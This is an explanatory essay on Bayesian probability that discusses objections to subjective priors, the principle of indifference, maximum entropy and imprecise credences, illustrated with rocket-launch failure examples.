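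In another example, two people agree on a probability until they see the same evidence. Suppose one gives a rocket a 10% chance of having a flaw and the other gives it 90%. Before a fair coin is tossed, both give a 50% chance that either the rocket has a flaw and the coin lands heads, or it has no flaw and the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, this is true only if the rocket has a flaw, so their answers change to 10% and 90%. They already disagreed about the rocket and the coin toss only revealed it, so the result is less paradoxical than it looks.

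Nielsen and Stewart also weaken the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so that people must be certain that they will eventually either agree or polarise, but not that they will agree. For example, suppose one person gives a 50% credence to a coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest evenly over all possible biases, while another spreads all of their credence evenly. If the coin isn't fair, they will end up agreeing. If it is fair, the first will become almost certain that the limiting frequency of heads is exactly one-half, while the second will still give this probability 0. The first person should therefore think that agreement and polarisation are equally likely.

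In 1979 the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues observed something similar when they gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies about whether it deters crime. Both groups came away more convinced of their original views. Other psychologists thought no rational method of weighing evidence could produce this result. Nielsen and Stewart show that a rational method could, if the groups disagreed about how likely such studies would be if the death penalty deterred crime and how likely they would be if it didn't. But this doesn't show that the people in the experiment were rational. They may have had good reasons for trusting some studies more than others, or they may have looked harder for faults in the studies they disliked.

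## What are the main objections to subjective priors, and how good are the replies?

Two people with different priors can still disagree after seeing the same evidence, so it matters whether a prior can be wrong. Suppose a man gives Neutron a 99.9% chance of failing on its first flight because its name has seven letters. If his credences are coherent, a strict subjective Bayesian can't say he has made a mistake. Critics take this as a sign that the theory leaves out most of what makes a probability reasonable.

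### Anything goes

Many Bayesians agree with the critics and add further rules. Wilde and Williamson (2015), in *Bayesianism and Information*, set out the three that Bayesians argue about:

- **Probability:** credences should obey the rules of probability.
- **Calibration:** credences should match physical probabilities, as far as the evidence reveals them.
- **Equivocation:** credences should otherwise be non-committal between the possible outcomes.

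Strict subjectivists such as de Finetti accept only the probability rule. Richard Jeffrey and Colin Howson add calibration, and objective Bayesians accept both and add equivocation. Calibration is enough to deal with the man who counts letters, if he knows that about one in ten comparable flights fails. It doesn't help with an event that has no record, so that case requires equivocation.

The oldest form of equivocation is the principle of indifference, which Keynes named but didn't much like. Under this principle, if you know of no reason to favour any of several alternatives, you should give them all the same probability. For example, if a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, you should give each door a probability of 1/3.

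However, we can often list the alternatives in more than one way, and treating them as equally likely then gives different probabilities. If we list a rocket's first flight as either succeeding or failing, the probability of failure is 1/2. If we list success, failure before the stages separate, and failure afterwards, it is 2/3. An engineer who lists twelve ways of failing would get 12/13, or 92%, without having learned anything about how reliable the rocket is. *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that a short list of outcomes may also be the wrong list, though people sometimes think this difficulty affects only continuous quantities such as length.

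The list of outcomes can also still affect the probability after a fair amount of evidence. Suppose the rocket then flies eight times without failing, and we use Laplace's rule for several outcomes, which adds one imaginary flight for each outcome on the list. The probability that the next flight fails is 1/10 with two outcomes, 2/11 with three, and 12/21, or 57%, with thirteen.

In the best-known example with a continuous quantity, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot?

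| What we treat as uniform | The same event in those terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | at most 1/2 foot | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | at most 1/4 square foot | 1/4 |
| Volume | at most 1/8 cubic foot | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, and we have no more reason to be indifferent about length than about area or volume.

Physicists have nevertheless had great success with indifference. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell correctly predicted how gases behave, including their viscosity, by treating certain arrangements of molecules as equally possible, although he had no data on how often each occurred. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different lists of equally possible cases apply to photons and electrons, and that nobody could have worked out by pure thought which applies to which.

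### Indifference between problems

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes thought critics had been unfair to the principle of indifference. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he agreed that indifference between events is dangerous because it relies on intuition, and proposed indifference between problems instead. If two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we should assign the same probabilities in both.

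He tried this on a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Someone draws a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle). How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

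Jaynes imagined tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so if the puzzle has an answer, it can't depend on them. Suppose there is a smaller circle inside the first. A straw that crosses the smaller circle makes a chord in both. If the chords' endpoints were evenly spread around the larger circle, they wouldn't be evenly spread around the smaller one, which excludes the answer 1/3. A similar argument about moving the circle sideways excludes 1/4 and leaves 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle until 128 had landed across it, and the chord lengths closely matched his prediction.

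This result is impressive, but it may show only that Jaynes described straw-tossing correctly. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same requirements about rotation, size and position. The requirements have different mathematical consequences depending on how we imagine choosing the chord, and Jaynes assumed that where the straw lands doesn't depend on where the circle is. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) interprets indifference as requiring only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then allowed.

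Jaynes's approach seems too restrictive for the cube factory. Suppose lengths and areas must follow the same distribution, because nothing in the problem favours either. A length below 1/2 has the same probability as an area below 1/4, because they are the same event. But if lengths and areas follow the same distribution, a length below 1/4 must also have that probability, which leaves none for lengths between 1/4 and 1/2. Repeating the argument with other numbers rules out every size except zero and the maximum. Jaynes recognised this kind of difficulty in von Mises's puzzle about a mixture of wine and water, and suggested that such problems may leave so much unspecified that no solution can satisfy all the requirements.

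A more recent attempt averages over every possible way of choosing at random. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, proves that if the averaging treats equal lengths alike, the result is a uniform distribution over length, whatever the other details. But he also proves that no distribution can both treat equal lengths alike and stay the same when we stretch some lengths and shrink others. We therefore can't use averaging to decide whether to measure the cubes by length or by volume, and he concludes that the answer must come from a physical model.

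That seems right. If the factory sets a saw to a random length, we should apply the principle of indifference to length, and if it pours a random amount of metal into an adjustable mould, we should apply it to volume. But this requires background knowledge about the factory, and the principle was supposed to work without any.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which makes better use of evidence. Under this principle, we choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the evidence. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ *p* log *p*. It is largest when the probabilities are all equal and falls to 0 when one outcome is certain.

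For example, suppose we know that 10% of comparable flights fail and that there are two kinds of failure. The principle gives 90% to success and 5% to each kind of failure. If we later divide failures into twelve kinds, the total probability of failure is still 10%, because the evidence fixes it. This is a clear improvement on simple indifference, which gave 92%.

If the evidence shows only that the chance of failure is between 5% and 20%, the principle gives 20%, which is the closest to an even split. Wilde and Williamson defend this kind of choice with an argument from Flemming Topsøe. Suppose a person's loss is −log of the credence they gave to whatever happens, so that giving a low credence to the actual outcome is very costly. With natural logarithms, the average losses are:

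| Credence in failure | Average loss if the chance is 5% | Average loss if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.50 |

A credence of 20% has the smallest worst-case loss, 0.50. But it does worse than the other two credences if the true chance is 5%, so the argument will persuade only people who want to guard against the worst case. It isn't obvious that everybody should want that, especially if delaying a safe launch is also expensive.

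The choice of description also remains a problem. Shackel and Rowbottom argue that Bertrand's puzzle undermines maximum entropy as well as indifference. According to *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008), maximum entropy is unreliable as a general method, partly because its results depend on which distribution we use to represent complete ignorance. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) explains that objective Bayesians also disagree about what should have its entropy maximised.

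In *Objective Bayesianism*, Jon Williamson, a leading objective Bayesian, now rejects the common assumption that evidence uniquely determines rational credences. His position is closer to a moderate permissivism than the word "objective" suggests. Calibration is a good reply to the "anything goes" objection when there is a relevant record. When there isn't, the objective Bayesian still has to choose how to describe the possibilities, and this choice can matter as much as a subjectivist's choice of prior.

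### Do priors belong in science?

Even a sensible prior may seem out of place in a scientific paper, because readers want to know what the data show rather than what the author already believed. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts how Neyman, Karl Pearson and especially Ronald Fisher strongly resisted a revival of Bayesian methods early in the twentieth century. Efron (1986), in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, considered frequentist methods more objective because they do without priors, and counted this as an advantage. Wasserman (2008), in *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, thought frequentist thinking still dominated statistics, though it was less dominant in related fields such as machine learning.

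A critique quoted in *If you're already using sophisticated non-Bayesian methods such as those of Tibshirani* (2013) gives a good example of how hard it can be to choose a prior. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many ordinary people would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks if an experimenter told them to. A scientist could have given that result a low prior, because hardly anyone thinks they would do it themselves, or a high one, because people generally accept authority. According to the critique, Fisher's significance tests partly avoid this problem.

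One reply is that frequentist methods also depend on the analyst's choices. Suppose an engineer tests a part, which passes nine tests and fails three, and she wants to know whether this is surprisingly good for a part that fails half the time. If she had planned to run twelve tests, such a part would do at least this well 7% of the time. If she had planned to stop at the third failure, it would do so 3% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is significant only under the second plan, even though the tests and their results are identical. *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* criticizes this kind of test for replacing the actual result with a class of results that somebody made up.

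A frequentist can answer that the engineer's plan is a fact about the experiment, which she can register in advance and others can check. But she can also publish her prior, and readers can then try different ones. This is called prior sensitivity analysis, and it often narrows a disagreement. Maria and Tom, for example, gave a hidden flaw probabilities of 1% and 20%, and their company postpones a launch if a flaw is more likely than not. After a test result with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a flaw, anyone whose prior was above 1/11, or about 9%, should vote to postpone. Maria and Tom therefore only need to agree on whether the prior probability was above 9%, and a report can state that threshold without taking a side.

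Another reply is that we can test priors. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, treat the prior as part of a statistical model, and recommend comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the real data. They describe a study of income and voting in the United States that began with a model in which income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi have also met Bayesians who refused to check their models because they thought a subjective model couldn't be wrong.

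We can check priors for launches in the same way. An analyst who uses a separate uniform prior for the failure rate of every new rocket should expect about half of early flights to fail. That would be about 75 of Cross and Vesely's 151 flights, but only 15 failed, so her prior was bad for rockets of that type. The check works only because she used the same prior for many flights.

Some statisticians go further and deny that a prior has to be a belief. *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010) describes priors as reference tools for handling data, and *Against overly restrictive definitions* objects to defining Bayesian statistics as the analysis of subjective beliefs. In 2017 Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig proposed that statisticians stop arguing over "objective" and "subjective" and discuss more specific virtues, such as transparency, impartiality and awareness of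 other perspectives. This is good advice for data analysis, but if the prior is only a tool, it isn't clear what the resulting 10% for Neutron's flight means, since it is neither a frequency nor anyone's belief.

Kyburg and Teng (2013), in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, compared the two approaches by making them bet. A computer tossed a coin with an unknown bias and offered tickets at random prices, each paying $1 if the next toss was heads. One player started with a uniform prior and updated it. The other calculated a 90% confidence interval and bet only when the price was outside it. In one set of trials, each could bet on up to half the tosses, and the average profits per allowed bet were:

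| Tosses | Uniform prior | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| 10 | $0.31 | $0.29 |
| 20 | $0.32 | $0.39 |
| 50 | $0.33 | $0.44 |

The confidence player did better from about 20 tosses onward, but largely because it waited for good prices. The Bayesian player bet on the last half of the tosses whatever the price, which a real Bayesian wouldn't do. When both could bet on all of 20 tosses, the Bayesian player made $0.30 per toss and the confidence player $0.21. The three-toss result is more relevant to one-off events. With so little data, the confidence interval covers nearly every possible value, so it gives a player who relies on it almost no guidance.

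### A prior of zero

A person who starts out certain of something false can't correct the error by applying Bayes' theorem. If an engineer gives a probability of 0 to the hypothesis that cold weather makes a seal leak, the odds are 0, and 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0. Her probability would stay at 0 even if she watched the seal leak on a hundred cold mornings. And if she gave a probability of 0 to the leaks themselves, applying the theorem after seeing one would mean dividing by zero.

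The usual reply is to add a rule called regularity, which requires giving some positive probability to everything that is possible. This rule has odd results if it is the only extra one, even though it seems like ordinary open-mindedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it would allow someone to be 99.9% sure that a particular sentence rules the universe, but not to give that idea a probability of 0.

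Regularity is also impossible to follow when there are too many possibilities. At most ten incompatible outcomes can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. We could list every outcome with a positive probability by working through these groups, but no list, even an infinite one, can include every point on a line. So if a coin's bias could be any number from 0 to 1, nearly all the exact values must have a probability of 0. Some philosophers avoid this by using infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. This means leaving Kolmogorov's standard theory, which doesn't allow them as probabilities.

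Ordinary updating also can't correct mistakes about evidence. Once a person updates on an abnormal test reading, their credence that the reading was normal becomes 0 and stays there, even if they later find that they misread the gauge. Jeffrey's version of updating allows evidence to raise a credence to, say, 0.99 instead of 1.

In practice, a tiny prior can be nearly as bad as a prior of 0. If the engineer gives her hypothesis a prior of one in a trillion, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises its probability only to about one in a billion. Regularity ensures that enough evidence could change her mind, but she may not get that evidence before the launch.

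The Swiss statistician Frank Hampel, in *Potential Surprises* (2011), thinks people handle such cases differently. He measures the surprise of an event by −log of its probability given a person's background knowledge, so an event with a probability of 0 is infinitely surprising. When the surprise is infinite or close to it, he thinks we should replace the background assumptions instead of adjusting the probabilities. For example, Hampel had found that the Arctic warbler, a small bird, had the same song in Poland and South China, and was astonished to hear a very different one in Japan. The Japanese birds turned out to be a different subspecies, and ornithologists were investigating whether they were a separate species. Hampel's account describes realistically how people learn from a shock, but it doesn't fill the gap it identifies in the Bayesian method because it gives no rule for choosing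 the new assumptions.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A Bayesian can't list every possible explanation in advance, so he or she usually adds a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". But it is hard to say how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

Suppose a rocket's tank pressure drops during a test, in an unusual pattern. The engineers think of two possible causes:

| Cause | Prior | Probability of the pattern | Product |
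|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty valve | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Faulty sensor | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Something else | 0.1 | ? | ? |

If the pattern has a probability of 0.01 given "something else", the catch-all's posterior is 0.001/0.013, or about 8%. If it has a probability of 0.5, the posterior is 0.05/0.062, or about 81%. Both 0.01 and 0.5 are guesses about how an unknown cause would behave, and it is hard to see what could justify either.

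Some philosophers reply that scientists only need to compare the hypotheses they have. The pressure drop makes the valve and the sensor equally probable, whatever we put in the bottom row. That may be enough to decide which part to inspect first, but not whether to launch, because the probability of failure depends on all the causes, including those nobody has thought of.

A better reply is to estimate the probability of the catch-all from experience, as with the earlier allowance for unlisted rocket failures. This works reasonably well for rockets and reactors, but for a new kind of technology nobody knows which track record to use.

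Another objection is that Bayes' theorem doesn't tell people how to revise their probabilities when they think of a new hypothesis, because having an idea isn't the same as learning that something is true. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the old hypotheses should keep the same probabilities relative to each other. This is a sensible default, though a new idea can also make an old one look worse. Gelman and Shalizi see this difficulty as a reason not to take the Bayesian picture too literally. In that picture, a person is certain that the truth is among the model's hypotheses, which working scientists almost never believe. Scientists find out that a model is inadequate by checking it against data, and then they build another.

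### Evidence that everyone already knows

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised what is now called the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But a Bayesian should already have given the shift a probability of 1, because it was known. If the evidence E has probability 1, then P(H | E) = P(H) for any hypothesis H, so E doesn't support H at all.

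This problem looks especially serious for one-off events, because the whole case for a probability may rest on background knowledge K. If K already includes the failure record, the test results and the maker's experience, none of these seems able to support anything.

One reply is to ask what the person's credence would have been without the evidence. Suppose three valves stuck last year, and an engineer now suspects for the first time that a bad new lubricant caused this. She might decide that her credence that the lubricant was bad would have been 2% if no valves had stuck. If the sticking is 20 times more likely with a bad lubricant, her odds are 1/49 × 20, so her credence should be 29%. But she thought of the lubricant only because the valves stuck, so she never had a credence of 2%. If she had imagined 10% instead, her answer would be 69%.

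Daniel Garber suggested another reply in 1983. Einstein already knew about the shift in Mercury's orbit, but in 1915 he learned that his theory explained it, and this discovery could raise his credence in the theory. This reply fits Einstein's case well, but it makes the support depend on when a person did the calculation, whereas we want to say that Mercury's orbit still supports the theory today.

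The problem matters less for the probability of an event than for the support of a theory. P(failure | K) has to take all of K into account, but it doesn't matter when each part was learned. An analyst can also measure what one fact contributes by comparing the probability with and without it, as the rocket analyst did earlier with the engine test. The main risk is that she counts the test result twice, because she has to set her starting probability as if she didn't know the result and may not manage to do so properly.

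### Convenient priors and bad reports

A dishonest analyst can choose a prior to get the conclusion a customer wants, and readers couldn't tell from the calculation. If a test result has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a flaw and the customer wants the probability of a flaw to be 5%, the analyst needs prior odds of 1/190, or a prior probability of about 0.5%.

Carelessness is probably more common than dishonesty. *Irony and Bad Faith* (2012) quotes the Bayesian statistician James Berger, who complained of people who pretend to be subjectivists but use standard priors that experts know to be terrible. He wrote that "subjectivism is then being used as a shield to hide ignorance". One defence of stating a prior openly is that it admits the analyst's bias. *What did Nate Silver just say?* (2013) says that such admissions are welcome but may not be enough, because people may be better at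 exposing others' biases than their own.

As simple precautions, analysts can write down the prior before they see the data, let someone with no stake in the result choose it, and show how the answer changes with other priors. These steps are effective against priors adjusted to fit a conclusion, but they don't help an honest expert who is bad at putting beliefs into numbers. In early experiments by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but more than a third of the ranges missed it.

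Structured expert elicitation is a set of methods for getting better numbers from experts. In the Sheffield method, which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, experts first write down their judgments privately, so that the most confident person doesn't sway the others. They then discuss their reasons and try to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing those reasons. A facilitator also shows them what their answers imply. In the contrast agent case, two reasonable judgments led to a prior that few doctors would accept, and a doctor who saw what the prior implied would probably have changed one of the judgments.

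Roger Cooke's method relies less on agreement. Experts give ranges for the quantities of interest and for some test quantities whose true values the analyst knows. An expert gets more weight if the right share of the true values falls inside their ranges and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used this method. They used some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to judge the results. On a measure that combined accuracy with informativeness, weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. This is good evidence that test questions are useful. But the performance-weighted ranges did better mainly because they were narrower, and equal weighting was more accurate at capturing the right share of true values. The method also needs test questions that resemble the real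 one. An expert who is good at estimating valve wear may have no special skill at estimating the risk from a technology that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can write test questions with known answers about such technologies.

### Why act on a credence?

Hájek complains that "no-theory" theories don't explain why a person should act on their prior, even when it is honest, carefully reported and coherent. Bishop Butler called probability "the very guide of life", and it is reasonable to expect a theory of probability to explain why it is a good guide.

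A subjectivist can reply that credences guide action because, on Ramsey's account, we work out people's credences from what they prefer to do. This explains why people act on their credences, but not why doing so should benefit them. Suppose a walker believes that 5% of yellow toadstools are poisonous, when 80% are. To him, a good meal is worth 1 and an illness is worth −10. By his own credences, which are coherent, eating a toadstool has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, so he should eat it. If he acts on those credences, he will actually lose an average of 7.8 per toadstool.

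The toadstool example comes from Ramsey. He thought that we should judge people's habits of forming opinions, and that if someone habitually judges toadstools by their colour, their best credence that a yellow one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow ones that are. This gives the walker a reason to prefer 80% to 5%. But it is a calibration rule, so a subjectivist who accepts it has given up the claim that coherence is enough.

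Subjectivists can also recommend deferring to experts. In Haim Gaifman's definition, you treat a weather forecaster as an expert if learning that she gives rain a 10% chance would lead you to give it 10% too. Most people use forecasts this way, but the definition applies equally to someone who defers to an astrologer. We have to mention the forecaster's record to explain why she is the better choice.

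A subjectivist can give that kind of answer for Neutron. Giving a 10% chance of failure to the first flights of rockets from experienced developers is a habit, and Cross and Vesely's flights show that it would have served people fairly well. There is no such habit to assess for a catastrophe caused by a technology that nobody has invented. A subjectivist can tell people how to act on whatever credence they have, but can't give them a reason to start with one in a hundred instead of one in a million.

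## Should the answer be a range instead of a single number?

If there is no good reason to start from a credence of one in a hundred instead of one in a million, a person could give a range, or decline to give a probability at all.

A single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, as a simpler case illustrates. A woman who has watched a coin land heads about 500 times in 1,000 tosses gives it a 50% chance of landing heads next time. Her brother gives a boxer called Adams a 50% chance of beating one called Brown, because he has never heard of either. Their credences are the same, but she has a great deal of evidence and he has almost none.

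### Weight, risk and uncertainty

Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its weight. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 book on probability, he wrote that a probability depends on the balance of favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence can therefore raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but always adds weight. Keynes wasn't sure how much weight mattered, and he thought we can only sometimes say which of two arguments has more. A thousand coin tosses clearly carry more weight than ten, but it is hard to say whether a boxer's record carries more than a report on his training.

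In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the kind we can't measure, now called Knightian uncertainty. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk, but a manufacturer considering enlarging his factory faces uncertainty, because too few cases are similar enough to count. Knight describes the manufacturer as judging both how the investment will turn out and how far to trust that estimate. His decision depends as much on the second judgment as on the first.

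Knight didn't think the boundary was sharp, since nothing is absolutely unique. He also noticed that we can find comparable cases by looking at how often the same person has been right about all sorts of other things.

Keynes (1937) wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* that for some matters, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He added that because we have to act, we behave as if we had calculated the probabilities.

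His claim is too strong if it means that we know nothing about such matters. Someone in 1937 could reasonably have been more confident that the price of copper wouldn't rise a thousandfold by 1957 than that it wouldn't double. Comparisons like this rule out some probabilities but leave more than one.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people prefer to bet on probabilities they know. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people do this deliberately, even though it breaks Savage's rules for rational choice. In the version of his example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays the same prize:

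| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Proportion of winning marbles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they are maximising expected utility, the first preference means that they have a higher credence in red than in blue. The second means that they have a higher credence in blue or yellow than in red or yellow, and so a higher credence in blue than in red. No single set of credences fits both choices.

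One explanation is suspicion. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein point out that people who offer bets in real life often have an advantage, and someone who expects this may avoid any bet the other side could have rigged. Some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than economists usually assume.

The preference may also not be rational. If you can choose between blue and yellow, and you toss a fair coin to decide, your chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. That is the same chance as for red, so there seems to be no good reason to pay extra to bet on red.

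### A set of probabilities

Defenders of imprecise probability think that the Ellsberg choices can be rational, and that a single number is often the wrong response to limited evidence. Adam Elga (2010) rejects their view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives an example that makes it attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste seems unjustified, and a faster computer wouldn't help. The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that in such cases a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". A range, such as 10% to 80%, seems to reflect the evidence better.

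Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and James Joyce represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions, each of which is a complete and coherent assignment of probabilities. For Ellsberg's urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, but in each function the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to 2/3. We would lose that last fact if we recorded only the range for each colour.

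When new evidence arrives, every member of the committee updates in the usual way. If their credences in a hidden flaw run from Maria's 1% to Tom's 20%, the weaker test result from that example changes the range to 9–71%.

Ranges can also come from precise probabilities. Suppose each of the rocket's twenty critical parts has a 1% chance of failing. If we don't know how their failures are related, the chance that at least one fails could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

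Levi thought sets of probabilities were also better than averages for representing disagreement. Suppose two analysts both treat the failures of two parts as independent, but one gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and the other gives 2/3. Their average probability for each failure is 1/2. Their average probability that both parts fail is 5/18, but independence would require 1/4. The averages therefore make the failures dependent, which neither analyst believes.

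A range also lets someone turn down both sides of a bet. Someone with a single credence always expects at least one side to be no worse than refusing. A person might pay 5 cents for the Neutron ticket but want 20 cents to sell it. A range of 5% to 20% describes that person well, but de Finetti's definition of credence does not allow for them.

### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that there is no good account of how people with ranges should act. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. You know that you will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, and that your opinion about H won't change in between. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B does the reverse. Here are the expected gains if your range for H is 10% to 80%:

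| Choice | Expected gain if P(H) is 10% | Expected gain if P(H) is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Accept B only | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Accept both | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

A person with a single credence will accept A if that credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they will always accept at least one. With the range, your committee disagrees about each bet, so it is natural to say that you may refuse A and then refuse B. But you would then get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed you $5.

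Elga considers several ways to avoid this. You could bet as if your credence were 45%, the midpoint of the range, but if the evidence doesn't justify having exactly that credence, it would be odd for it to justify betting as if you had it. Refusing A could narrow your range to 60% to 80%, so that you then accept B, but by the same rule, putting on a raincoat could make you more confident that it will rain. Or you could keep your range and plan to accept B whenever you refuse A. Elga replies that if you care only about money, accepting B has the same possible results whether or not anyone offered you A, so having refused A can't require you to accept B.

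However, Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that his argument doesn't rule out one decision rule. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had pointed out that you could choose the option with the highest minimum expected gain, taking your later choices into account. If you accept A, you will then accept B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because B alone has a minimum expected gain of −$7.50. Foreseeing this, you accept A. The rule also recommends the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn.

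Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) defends people who use more permissive rules. They argue that Elga's reasoning would also show that any two goods are comparable. Someone who can't rank a career as a doctor against one as a rock star could also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than necessary, but this hardly shows that they must secretly have a ranking. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also denies that Elga has established his conclusion.

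These replies seem to show that using a range need not be irrational. But anyone who uses a range has to consider bets together, and the rule that avoids Elga's trap has its own drawback.

### When learning widens the range

A puzzle from Roger White shows the drawback of using a range. Suppose the fight is over, but you haven't heard the result, and your range for Adams having won is 10% to 90%. A friend who knows the result paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the winner's name on the heads side and the loser's on the tails side. She tosses it, and it lands with "Adams" on top.

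Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if Adams won, so your credence is 10% to 90%. This widening is called dilation. The range would have been the same if "Brown" had been on top. White finds dilation absurd, because you knew in advance that you would end up with the wide range either way, and the name of an unknown boxer doesn't seem to be evidence about a coin.

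Defenders reply that each committee member has behaved sensibly. A member who is 90% sure that Adams won should take Adams's name on top as strong evidence of heads, while one who is 90% sure that Brown won should take it as evidence of tails. You don't know which of them to trust. The two possible end states also differ despite having the same range, because heads goes with a win for Adams in one and a win for Brown in the other. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories.

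Dilation is therefore less absurd than it looks, but it can give you a reason to pay to avoid evidence. Suppose you can bet on the coin, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. Without looking, you expect to gain $2.50. Once you look, your minimum expected gain is −$7.50, so under the rule used to answer Elga, you should refuse the bet. You should then be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look. A person with a single credence never has this kind of reason to avoid evidence.

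The puzzle also shows that a range's width doesn't measure the weight of evidence, since you learned something and the range grew.

### When the range never narrows

The widest possible range has the opposite problem, called belief inertia. Suppose your range for Adams winning is everything between 0 and 1, and you then get evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in his favour. A starting credence of one in a thousand rises to about 1%, but a starting credence of one in a million rises only to about one in 100,000. Every credence between 0 and 1 is the updated value of some starting credence in the range, so the range is still everything between 0 and 1. The same is true for any finite likelihood ratio.

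Walley accepted that complete ignorance has this result and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range. For example, a range of 0.1% to 99.9% becomes roughly 50% to 99.9999% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Seamus Bradley (2022) argues that a large class of imprecise credences doesn't suffer from inertia.

For example, take all the Beta priors worth two imaginary trials, however we divide these between occurrences and non-occurrences. Before any real trials, the probability of the event on the next one ranges from 0 to 1. After 100 trials without the event, it ranges from 0 to 2/102, or about 2%. If the priors were worth 200 imaginary trials, the upper end would still be about 67% after the same 100 trials. Somebody has to choose how many imaginary trials the priors are worth, because the evidence doesn't determine it.

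This is awkward for people who adopted ranges so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes how they can either accept inertia or avoid it in ways that seem to conflict with that aim. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that inertia is more widespread than the simplest cases suggest.

### One number that could easily move

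Many Bayesians would keep the single number and describe how easily new evidence would change it, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms called resilience. If the woman with the coin started with a uniform prior and now sees ten heads in a row, her credence in heads rises only from 50% to 50.5%. Her brother might go from 50% to 90% after one phone call to someone who follows boxing. Their conditional probabilities already include this difference, so neither needs a range to express it.

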